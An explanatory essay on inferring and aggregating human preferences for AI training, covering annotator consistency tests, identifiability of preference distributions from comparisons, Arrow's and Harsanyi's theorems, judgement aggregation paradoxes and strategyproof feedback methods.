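More informative questions can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose a user asks how often to service a boiler. One answer says once a year, and the other adds two paragraphs about costs, warranties and safety. Most annotators pick the short answer, but five pick the long one for different reasons:

| Why the annotator picked the long answer | What would reveal this |
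|---|---|
| Clicked the wrong button | Picks the short answer next time |
| Misread "once a year" as "once a decade" | Withdraws the choice after rereading their own reason |
| Thought the user was also asking about costs | Gives a reason that fits a different question |
| Liked both and had to pick one | Marks both as acceptable |
| Thinks people should have the full facts before deciding | Stands by the choice and picks fuller answers to similar questions |

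Repeating a question is the easiest way to test whether someone's ratings are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before 68% of the time. If there were only two options and people's errors were independent each time, this would mean they pick the answer they consistently prefer about 80% of the time. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

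People seem to be steadier when they judge how similar two answers are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), such ratings changed by an average of at most 0.33 points on a five-point scale, even though the researchers had reversed the order of the answers. They also included pairs of identical answers to check that people were paying attention, and 46 of the 48 ratings of these pairs were the highest possible. Questions with a known answer could also keep a system that learns whose ratings to trust from mistaking honest dissenters for people who have the scale upside down, since only the dissenters would answer them correctly.

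Asking people to explain their ratings might expose a lasting mistaken belief, which asking them to rate again won't. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They explained each label and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations held up. A label counted as an error only if its annotators rejected every explanation they had given for it, so two people could disagree without either being wrong. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models could generate and check such explanations, which would make the test cheaper. However, people may defend a careless choice with a reason they thought of afterwards.

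When annotators must choose between two answers, their choice doesn't show whether they would also accept the other one. A "both acceptable" option separates mild preferences from real objections. It works best alongside a question about which answer the annotator would choose, because acceptance alone doesn't show preference. Including one plainly bad answer would also show whether an annotator accepts everything.

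Finally, researchers can compare a person's answers to similar questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does this for two datasets of human ratings used to study how AI systems should behave. It counts two ratings as inconsistent if the same person's scores for similar items differ by 15 points or more, and finds enough inconsistency to suggest that a significant fraction of the ratings don't express stable preferences. But some of those differences may be sensible, because similar items can differ in a detail that matters to the rater.

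An annotator could pass all four tests and still not be expressing their values. Someone paid a fixed amount per comparison may come to favour short answers because they are quicker to read, and may sincerely describe them as clearer. Their choices would be stable and consistent. To find the cause, researchers would have to pay some annotators by the hour and see whether their preferences changed.

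## How many answers per person are needed to recover a group's values

A group that splits evenly between two chatbot answers may consist of people who don't mind which one they get, or of two halves that disagree strongly. In the second case, either answer would disappoint half the group.

Asking everyone the same question again can separate the two groups when one vote each can't, as with the earlier vote of 56% to 44%. Indifferent people who pick at random give the same answer twice 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of the time. People who have a favourite and pick it 90% of the time do so 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. With 100 people in a group, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points or less, so even a small test would show the difference.

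Memory can spoil this test. If indifferent people remembered and repeated their first answer 64% of the time, and otherwise picked at random, they would also give matching answers 82% of the time. Waiting longer before asking again should help, as should asking a different question that depends on the same preference.

### One comparison each

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, worked out what an observer can learn from a large population when each person answers only one or two questions. In their model, a list of numbers φ describes the features of each chatbot answer, such as its length and formality. A person's *type* θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and their utility from an answer is

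θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The squares of each person's weights add up to one, so people differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. When someone compares two answers, they pick the one with the higher utility. Their choice depends only on q, the difference between the two answers' lists of features, and they pick the first answer if θ·q is positive. Ge and colleagues also assume that the observer can find a pair of answers with any combination of feature differences.

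With two features, we can draw each type of person and each question as an arrow on a page. A person says yes to every question whose arrow lies within 90 degrees of their own. If the observer picks questions at random, the arrows for the "yes" questions spread evenly on both sides of the person's arrow, so their average points in the same direction. If every "no" counts as zero, the average is 1/π times the person's arrow.

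The observer needs to ask each person only one random question. Averaging the results over everyone and multiplying by π gives an estimate of the group's average type. This estimate is enough to find the answer with the highest total utility, because the average utility of any answer is the average type multiplied by φ. For a given accuracy, the number of people the proof requires grows only in proportion to the number of features.

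The average type doesn't show how people differ. In one group, half the people might want long answers and half short ones, and nobody cares about formality. Another group might be evenly split over formality, and nobody cares about length. The average type is zero in both groups and every question splits both evenly, so the observer can't tell which feature people disagree about. In the first group, a long answer helps half the people at the expense of the others, while a more formal answer harms nobody. Anyone who wants to avoid unequal outcomes therefore needs to know which group they have.

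### Two comparisons each

Two questions to the same person can tell these groups apart:

| | Group split over length | Group split over formality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and formal, or short and informal? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Long and informal, or short and formal? | 50% each | 50% each |
| People who pick the same length both times | everyone | nobody |

Each question on its own splits both groups evenly. An observer can tell the groups apart only if they know which two answers came from the same person.

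Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of types, meaning the share of people of each type. One comparison per person is enough to identify the average of any *odd* quantity, which changes sign if we reverse a person's type, such as the weight on length, θ₁. One comparison isn't enough to identify the average of *even* quantities such as θ₁², which measures how much people care about length in either direction. But we can build any even quantity from products of two odd ones, as θ₁² is θ₁ times θ₁. Each of a person's two answers carries information about an odd quantity, so multiplying the two answers and averaging over people gives the average of the even one. Multiplying answers from two different people would give only the product of the averages, which is zero in both groups above.

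A single graded comparison, which asks whether someone prefers one answer to another by more than a fixed amount, can also identify the whole distribution. In the group split over length, many people strongly prefer a long answer to an equally formal short one, but in the other group nobody does. The proof works for almost any fixed amount, but it assumes that everyone means the same thing by "strongly", and real people may not.

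These proofs assume unlimited people. With a limited number, two answers each are enough to estimate how much people vary, but finer details are harder to estimate. One example is the average of θ₁⁴, which gives more weight to people with extreme views. If everyone answers four questions, the number of people that the proof shows to be sufficient grows roughly with the square of the number of features. If everyone answers only two, it grows with the 14th power. Fewer people may be enough in practice, but learning a distribution that is identifiable in theory could still require far too many people to be practical.

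### Three-way answers and longer rankings

Someone who ranks A above B above C has in effect answered three linked questions at once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Chidambaram and colleagues that, in their setting, two-way comparisons cannot identify hidden differences between people's preferences, while three-way answers or rankings can. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for people who pick the best of three options. Both results depend on assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

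Without enough structure, even complete rankings of three options can be too short. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four chatbot answers:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second population | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both populations, everyone puts answers A and B above C and D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Any three of the answers include only one of these two disputed pairs, so every ranking of three answers is equally common in both populations. Asking each person to compare both A with B and C with D would distinguish the populations, even though this takes only two comparisons and a ranking of three answers contains three.

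Li and colleagues adapt an older result to show that identifying more groups can require rankings of more options. Rankings of m options can fail to identify k groups when m is at most 2k − 1, so two groups may need rankings of four options, and four groups may need rankings of eight. When they trained a small language model on simulated comparisons of two options, it sorted the comparisons into three or four groups no better than chance.

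Ranking eight chatbot answers is a lot of work, so a language model lengthens the rankings by writing extra answers. The system assumes that people would rank all of these below the original answers. This assumption is reasonable on average. In one dataset, a model trained to score answers put over 81% of the extra answers below the existing ones. Tripling the length of the rankings in this way improved performance by 4.6%. But nobody has ranked the extra answers, so they can't reveal anything new about what people want. The proof that longer rankings identify the groups covers rankings in which an extra answer could have come first, whereas this system always places the extra answers below the original ones.

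### Fixed reference points

Another way to learn more from each person is to ask how good an answer is by a fixed standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that judgements of an answer's utility follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and s, or adding the same amount to every r, leaves all the win rates unchanged.

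Fang and colleagues add two thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", and ask whether each answer clears them. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the utilities at the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgements above each one. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + sz₁.

Put the thresholds at 0 and 1, and compare a blunt answer with a cautious one:

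| | At least acceptable | Excellent | Mean r | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cautious answer | 98% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In a direct comparison, each answer would win half the time. The reference points show that opinions of the blunt answer vary widely, while almost everyone finds the cautious one acceptable but not excellent. The observer can learn this without knowing which answers came from the same person. But a large s could mean either that different people disagree or that the same people keep changing their minds. A normal distribution also describes a group with two opposed camps poorly, because it has only one peak. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on existing preference datasets, the threshold labels came from reward models or from language models acting as judges, so we don't yet know how consistently people would apply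 such thresholds.

### Win rates can hide intensity

Even an observer who knows that a group is divided may not know how much each side cares. Say 70% of people prefer answer y to the alternative by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% oppose it by 5. If they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, y wins

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51.4%

of comparisons. Yet for every 100 people, choosing y changes total utility by 70 × 1 − 30 × 5 = −80. If everyone instead preferred y by 0.055, it would win just as often and total utility would rise.

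The win rate doesn't show how strongly opponents dislike y, because each vote counts only once. An opponent whose utility for y is 1 lower than for the alternative still picks y 27% of the time. With a gap of 5, that falls to 0.7%, and a larger gap can hardly lower it further. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless the chance of picking an option rises linearly with its utility advantage, groups with different total utilities can always produce the same win rate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which option has the highest average utility when people's preferences differ.

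Asking each person the same question twice helps, but it doesn't always give the answer:

| Group | y wins | Same answer twice | Change in utility per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer y by 1, 30% oppose it by 5 | 51.4% | 72% | −80 |
| Everyone prefers y by 0.055 | 51.4% | 50% | +5.5 |
| 50% prefer y by 1.7, 50% oppose it by 1.5 | 51.4% | 72% | +10 |

Repeating the question distinguishes the second group from the other two, but not the first from the third. More repeats would narrow the possibilities further, but people would soon tire of them.

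Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much the utility gap varies between people, then use that estimate to approximately correct the predicted win rate. In the first group, the average gap is −0.8. If everyone had this gap, y would win 31% of the time. Given the correct variance, the method raises the prediction to 62%, which is closer to the true 51.4% but too high. The method works best when people's preferences don't differ too much.

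### When one answer is still enough

Ge and colleagues' result that one comparison per person is enough to maximise total utility seems to contradict this because it rests on different assumptions. They let the observer ask different people about many different pairs of options, whereas Halpern and colleagues consider a single pair.

We can fit the 70% and the 30% into Ge and colleagues' model. Let y be 5 units longer than the alternative and equally formal. The 30% care only about length and want short answers, so y costs them 5. The 70% put a weight of 0.2 on length and 0.98 on formality, so they gain 5 × 0.2 = 1. The average weight on length is

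0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16,

and 5 × −0.16 = −0.8, which is the right average change in utility.

Comparisons that involve formality reveal this, but comparisons of y with the alternative don't. When length and formality conflict, the 70% usually follow formality, which shows how little they care about length. Ge and colleagues show that the same reasoning works when people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

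It also depends on everyone caring equally overall. Suppose instead that nobody cares about formality, and the 30% lose 5 because they use the chatbot all day while the others rarely open it. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, the longer answer gets 70% of the votes on every pair. The method then ranks long answers as best, although they reduce total utility.

Comparisons can't show that people care equally, though giving everyone the same overall weight may be fair. Someone who chooses more consistently doesn't necessarily care more, as in the stork and shopper examples. The features must also be the right ones, and the observer must be able to find answers that differ in every combination of them. Ge and colleagues leave open what happens when the available questions are more limited.

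### What repeated answers leave open

Saravanan and colleagues study what the votes on a single question can reveal, without using utilities or features. They score a vote for one option as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and describe the group with three numbers. The *average lean* μ is the mean score. *Persistent disagreement* τ is the variance between people's own average scores. The *non-binary share* α is how often people would choose neither option if they could, because they think the options are equal, can't compare them or don't want to answer.

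Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. If the vote is even, every combination in which τ and α add up to at most 1 is possible. Repeated questions determine τ through a simple relationship:

chance that two different people disagree − chance that one person disagrees with themselves = τ/2.

In the divided group at the start of this section, two different people disagree 50% of the time, and the same person, asked twice, changes their answer 18% of the time. The gap is 32 percentage points, so τ = 0.64. In the indifferent group, both rates are 50%, so τ is zero. The observer can measure α directly by letting people abstain. Determining all three numbers requires both repeated questions and abstentions.

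An AI system might respond differently to each of the three numbers, by averaging out random variation, tailoring its answers when people persistently disagree, and asking for more detail when many people abstain. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations with the same vote shares. A rule that used only the votes chose the right response about as often as chance would, while one that also used repeated answers and abstentions reliably told the situations apart. The simulated people satisfied the theory's assumptions, including that nobody remembers their first answer.

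A high τ still doesn't prove that people have different values. They may consistently interpret the request differently, which is a common cause of disagreement between annotators. Similarly, α doesn't distinguish someone who finds two answers equally good from someone who refuses to judge. Separate buttons for "equally good", "can't compare" and "don't want to say" would help, if people used them as intended.

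### Differences that people don't notice

An even vote can also hide a large difference in quality that people fail to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model,

log-odds of picking the first option = η + βΔ.

Δ is how much better the first option would seem after careful thought. β measures how much attention people give to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the option they see first or the one with neater formatting. If 55% of people pick the first option, the log-odds are 0.2, which can arise in many ways:

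| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are nearly equal | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| The first is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The first is worse, but looks more polished | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Xing proves that comparison rates alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Linking each person's answers doesn't help here either, because in all three rows, people who answered twice would give the same answer both times 50.5% of the time.

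Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most people choose the better answer in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. People pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because B's advantage over C is much easier to see than A's. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks B above A.

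Xing looked for signs of such distortions in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. If a single score for each chatbot explained the results, the log-odds around any loop of three or more chatbots would cancel out. The part that didn't cancel was 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations containing only sampling noise. The difference was unlikely to be chance, but uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes combined many users and kinds of question, which can produce the same pattern.

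To separate these causes, researchers need data about how people reach their decisions. Xing suggests using response times and experiments that vary how much time, information or AI assistance people get. If the vote for an answer rises from 55% to 90% when annotators see a fact-checker's notes, they had probably missed something important. Showing the options in both orders would cancel out a tendency to pick the first one, but not a preference for neat formatting.

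### The cost of linking answers

Datasets for training AI systems often don't record which annotator gave which answer. This protects privacy but removes information that these methods need. To estimate how people differ, an observer only has to know that two answers came from the same person, not who that person is. The developer could link the two answers with a random code and use a new code for each pair. A ranking is even simpler, because it links several comparisons within one anonymous answer.

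Longer records pose a greater privacy risk. Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible patterns, but 30 have more than a billion, so a long record could single someone out even without a name. If the questions are about politics or religion, it could also expose views the person would rather keep private. A developer who wants to personalise a chatbot may need long records, but one who only wants to know how divided a group is can avoid them.

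Linking also reduces precision. A developer collecting 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 people once or 500 people twice. If the group is evenly divided and people pick their favourite 90% of the time, the 500 pairs measure the average lean only as precisely as about 610 single answers would. Saravanan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting mostly anonymous single answers and repeating questions with a smaller group.

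In the most demanding design that Shirali and colleagues consider, every type of person compares every pair of chatbot answers. A developer can then train a chatbot directly towards the highest average utility, but they prove that, with more than three types, any such method within a broad class must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. If ten types each answered at random, they would all agree on only 0.2% of comparisons. A developer can use the other comparisons by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires training and storing all those models and finding out each annotator's type.

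## What no rule for combining preferences can do

Even an AI system that knew exactly what each member of a group prefers would still need a rule for combining those preferences, called an aggregation rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that collective decisions arise throughout the making of an AI system, from choosing training data to choosing what the system should optimise. Social choice theorists, who study aggregation rules, have proved that some modest-sounding sets of demands are impossible for any rule to meet.

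### A vote that goes round in circles

Ana, Ben and Cal can afford one shared purchase, and they rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | heater | sofa | desk |
| Ben | sofa | desk | heater |
| Cal | desk | heater | sofa |

Ana and Cal prefer the heater to the sofa, Ana and Ben prefer the sofa to the desk, and Ben and Cal prefer the desk to the heater. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the flatmates buy, two of them would have preferred the same alternative. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

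If the flatmates vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote wins. For example, if they start with the heater against the sofa, the desk wins. An AI system that organised the votes could therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the order, even if it counted every vote correctly.

Three people can rank three options in 216 ways if we exclude ties, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common with more people and more options if every combination of rankings is equally likely. Even slight systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer.

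### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of some options and return a single ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
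|---|---|---|
| Any preferences | The rule works however people rank the options | Majority voting, used only where cycles can't occur |
| A proper ranking | The result covers every option, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | A fixed ranking that ignores everybody |
| Independence | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | The Borda count, which gives options points for their place in each person's ranking |
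| No dictator | There is no one whose preferences the group always follows | Adopting Ana's ranking |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options, but any four can be met together, as the last column shows.

We can use the flatmates' cycle to see why. Take a rule that meets the first four conditions, and say that some people *prevail* if the group always adopts any preference they share. By unanimity, all three flatmates prevail together. Suppose Ana and Ben also prevail as a pair. Both prefer the sofa to the desk, so the group must too, which leaves two possibilities for the heater:

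- The group ranks the heater above the desk. Only Ana prefers this, so she has got her way against Ben and Cal.
- The group ranks the heater no higher than the desk, and therefore below the sofa. Only Ben prefers the sofa to the heater, so he has got his way against Ana and Cal.

Either way, one person has beaten the other two on one pair of options. By independence, that person will win whenever the three split the same way on that pair, however they rank the third option.

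A person who prevails over everyone else on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose Ana prevails when the group compares the heater with the desk. She ranks the heater first, the desk second and the sofa third, while Ben and Cal both put the desk first. The group ranks the heater above the desk because Ana does, and the desk above the sofa because everyone does, so it must rank the heater above the sofa. Ben and Cal could have ranked the heater and the sofa in either order, so Ana prevails on that pair too. Repeating the argument shows that she prevails on every pair, which makes her a dictator. Similar reasoning works for a group of any size. If several people prevail together, we can divide them in two and show that one part prevails without the other, then repeat this until only one person is left.

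### Giving up a condition

Choosing a thermostat setting avoids the problem because not every set of preferences can arise. Each flatmate has a favourite temperature and likes other settings less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd, majority voting on them can't produce a cycle and the middle favourite beats every alternative. With the corrected settings from the first section (20, 23, 17, 20 and 17), 20°C beats 17°C by three votes to two and beats 23°C by four to one. The flatmates can disagree about the best temperature as long as they all judge the options along the same scale, but people choosing between a heater, a sofa and a desk may have no such scale.

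Discussion might help people find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes polls taken before and after group deliberation whose results fit this idea, though it says more evidence is needed. Other restrictions on preferences don't help. If three selfish people are dividing £90, any division will lose a majority vote to one that takes money from one person and gives some to each of the other two.

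A second way around Arrow's theorem is to give the rule more information than rankings contain. People could grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group could rank options by their middle grade. In the flatmates' cycle, the sofa would win if Ana and Ben both graded it good or better and no other option got such a grade from more than one person. This method meets all five conditions once we restate them for grades. It breaks Arrow's original version of independence, because two groups with identical rankings can get different results. The grades must also mean the same thing to everyone. If people's standards for "good" may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

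The third escape is to accept an incomplete ranking. A rule could put one option above another only when everyone prefers it. This never produces a cycle, but it would rank none of the options for Ana, Ben and Cal. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether conflicting values can always be ranked. A rule could instead compare every pair of options but allow ties that don't carry over, so that x ties with y and y ties with z, yet x beats z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there is a set of people who each have a veto.

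Most familiar voting methods, including the Borda count, give up independence instead, as do common methods of training AI systems on human feedback.

### When the rule must be a sum

The economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which a group has to add up its members' utilities. His theorem uses *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, which are derived from people's preferences between gambles. Suppose Ana finds a guaranteed 20°C exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of 23°C and a 30% chance of 17°C. If we give 17°C a utility of 0 and 23°C a utility of 1, then 20°C has a utility of 0.7.

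As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, the theorem makes three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility. The group's ranking also follows expected utility theory. And if a gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the group ranks it higher. It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum,

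U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility and every weight is positive.

A rule that considers only the worse-off person can also fail, by rejecting an option that everyone prefers. Ana and Ben have one heater. If one of them gets it, that person has a utility of 10 and the other has 0. If they share it, each has 4, so the rule favours sharing. Tossing a coin for the heater would give each an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the toss to sharing. But the rule scores either result of the toss as 0, so under expected utility theory it must also score the toss as 0 and rank it below sharing.

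One can resist the theorem by rejecting its assumptions. With equal weights, the coin toss scores no higher than giving Ana the heater outright, although the toss seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond concluded that a group's ranking needn't follow expected utility theory. Unanimous preference for a gamble is also a weaker reason to choose it than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. An AI system that had learned their beliefs as well as their preferences would have good reason not to help them fight.

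Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that outcomes with more total well-being are better. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities inferred from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. One option gives Ana a well-being of 9 and Ben 0, and another gives them 4 each. The first option has more total well-being (9 against 8), but the second has the higher sum of utilities (4 against 3). A utilitarian would therefore choose the first option, but Harsanyi's formula would favour the second.

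Harsanyi answered that Sen was proposing to maximise the same sum as a utilitarian would, but disguising the fact. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so there was no definite quantity for him to have confused with utility. On this view, the dispute is about what "well-being" means.

An AI developer should worry more about where the scores being combined come from. Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities that represent people's preferences between gambles. The scores in a Bradley–Terry model depend on how consistently people choose between options, and the people who supply the data usually don't choose between gambles, so the theorem gives no reason to add those scores.

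The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of Ana's utilities and halving her weight leaves the weighted total unchanged, and we can't learn from her choices between gambles which version to use. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a *weighted* form of utilitarianism. In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing from behind a similar veil of ignorance would protect the worst-off person instead. Both arguments require us to compare Ana's life with Ben's.

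### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Suppose Ana and Ben can afford only one of three heating plans, and each has zero utility without heating. The table compares three *welfare criteria*, which are ways of scoring how good an outcome is for the whole group. Bold marks the highest score in each of the last three columns.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worse-off person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
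| Heat Ana's room | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Heat both rooms briefly | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |
| Heat the living room | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |

The sum allows a large gain for Ana to outweigh a small loss for Ben. The second criterion depends only on the lower number. The product, which the mathematician John Nash used in his theory of bargaining, falls between them, because it penalises very unequal gains but still rewards a high total.

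These choices can change if we measure Ben's utility differently:

| | Sum chooses | Worse-off person chooses | Product chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Ana's room | both rooms | living room |
| Double all Ben's numbers | living room | living room | living room |
| Add 10 to all Ben's numbers | Ana's room | Ana's room | Ana's room |

Neither change affects Ben's own preferences, even between gambles. The sum requires a common unit for the two people, wherever each person's zero is, whereas the product requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Protecting the worse-off person requires knowing whether Ben at 3 is really worse off than Ana at 4. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) explains that utilitarians have to compare *differences* in utility between people, while a rule that favours the worst-off has to compare *levels*.

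Many economists, following Lionel Robbins in 1932, have doubted that comparing different people's utility means anything, because we have direct access only to our own minds. Harsanyi replied that we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He suggested that everyone's utility depends on their circumstances and on personal characteristics such as upbringing and genes, according to the same psychological laws. If we knew these laws and characteristics, we could work out how much each friend would enjoy the concert. In practice we know little about either and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. Harsanyi conceded that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure other people get from abstract art that we don't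 enjoy ourselves.

Harsanyi's proposal resembles the hope that a group can reveal what its members share, but observing more choices would not by itself provide a common unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Several methods described earlier set this unit by convention, in effect treating everyone as if they cared equally overall. That may be fair, but an AI system that adopts such a convention has made a moral choice about how much each person's gains count, and it should not report that choice as something it learned.

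The choice can reverse a decision. Majority voting maximises total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. If stakes differ, each person's vote must be weighted in proportion to their stake. In the earlier example, where 70% of people gain 1 from an answer and 30% lose 5, these weights would overturn the majority.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Groups also combine *judgements*, which are decisions to accept or reject statements that may be logically connected. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court with three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

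| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

List and Pettit proved that this isn't limited to majority voting either. No rule can accept any consistent sets of judgements, treat all people alike (*anonymity*) and treat all statements alike (*systematicity*), while always producing group judgements that are complete, consistent and *deductively closed*. Deductively closed means that the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

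The court example shows why. If the rule treats all judges alike and all statements alike, it can depend only on how many judges support a statement. Two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "the defendant broke it", and two accept "it is not the case that both are true". If two supporters are enough, the court accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the court can't accept the third statement, so to be complete it must accept that the first two are both true. It must then accept that there was a valid contract, even though that statement also has only two supporters.

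The court could vote on the premises and deduce the verdict, which finds the defendant liable, or vote only on the verdict, which finds the defendant not liable. Which method is more accurate depends on which premises are true. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the correct verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the verdict. But if only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly finds the defendant liable 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the verdict.

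Voting on premises gives the group reasons it can apply to later cases, but it can impose a verdict nobody wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees will each support giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so a vote on the premises approves it.

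The group must also agree on which statements are the premises. Some people reason from general principles to cases, while others are more confident in their judgment of the case and revise the principle to fit it. Voting on premises also gives up systematicity, the requirement that the group decide every statement in the same way. The group could instead accept only statements with very large majorities, but the court would then accept nothing.

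This matters for an AI system that learns principles as well as verdicts. Suppose annotators judge whether some information is dangerous, whether it is hard to find elsewhere, and whether a chatbot should refuse to give it. They all think the chatbot should refuse if and only if the information is both dangerous and hard to find. If they divide like the judges, a developer who trains the chatbot on majority opinions will teach it principles that require it to refuse, but also give it an example in which it helps. Adding annotators with the same mix of views would not remove the conflict, and the chatbot's behaviour in new cases might depend on whether the principles or the examples had more influence in training.

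The developer can find such conflicts by keeping each annotator's answers together. If one set of people supplies the principles and another the verdicts, the contradiction will look like ordinary disagreement between them. To resolve it, the developer still has to decide whether principles or verdicts take priority. List and Pettit note that the same problem can build up over time, as when a party votes to cut taxes in January, to spend more on defence in June, and then has to vote on other spending in September.

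### When people misreport what they want

So far we have assumed that the system knows everyone's true preferences. If people have to report their preferences, they may have reasons to lie. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three people use the Borda count to choose between four options, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. One ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins 11 points to 10. But if the first person dishonestly moves B to the bottom, B gets 9 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his method was meant for honest people.

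The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, shows that changing the voting method won't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. It covers any rule that picks a single winner, accepts all possible rankings and can pick at least three different options. Unless such a rule has a dictator, whose preferences alone decide the winner, someone can do better by misreporting in some situations.

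Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this result to AI training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total welfare. Methods that aren't strategyproof can do even worse. For one existing method, they showed that a single annotator can ruin the result for everyone else by pretending to care about a feature that affects nobody.

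Single-peaked preferences again make it possible to avoid this problem. If the flatmates use the average of their reported temperatures, the one who wants 23°C can get exactly 23°C by reporting 41°C. If they use the middle report, 20°C, reporting more than 23°C changes nothing, and reporting less than 20°C can only move the result further from 23°C. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method is similar. It estimates how much each annotator cares about each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If the AI system can vary the features independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator answers more questions.

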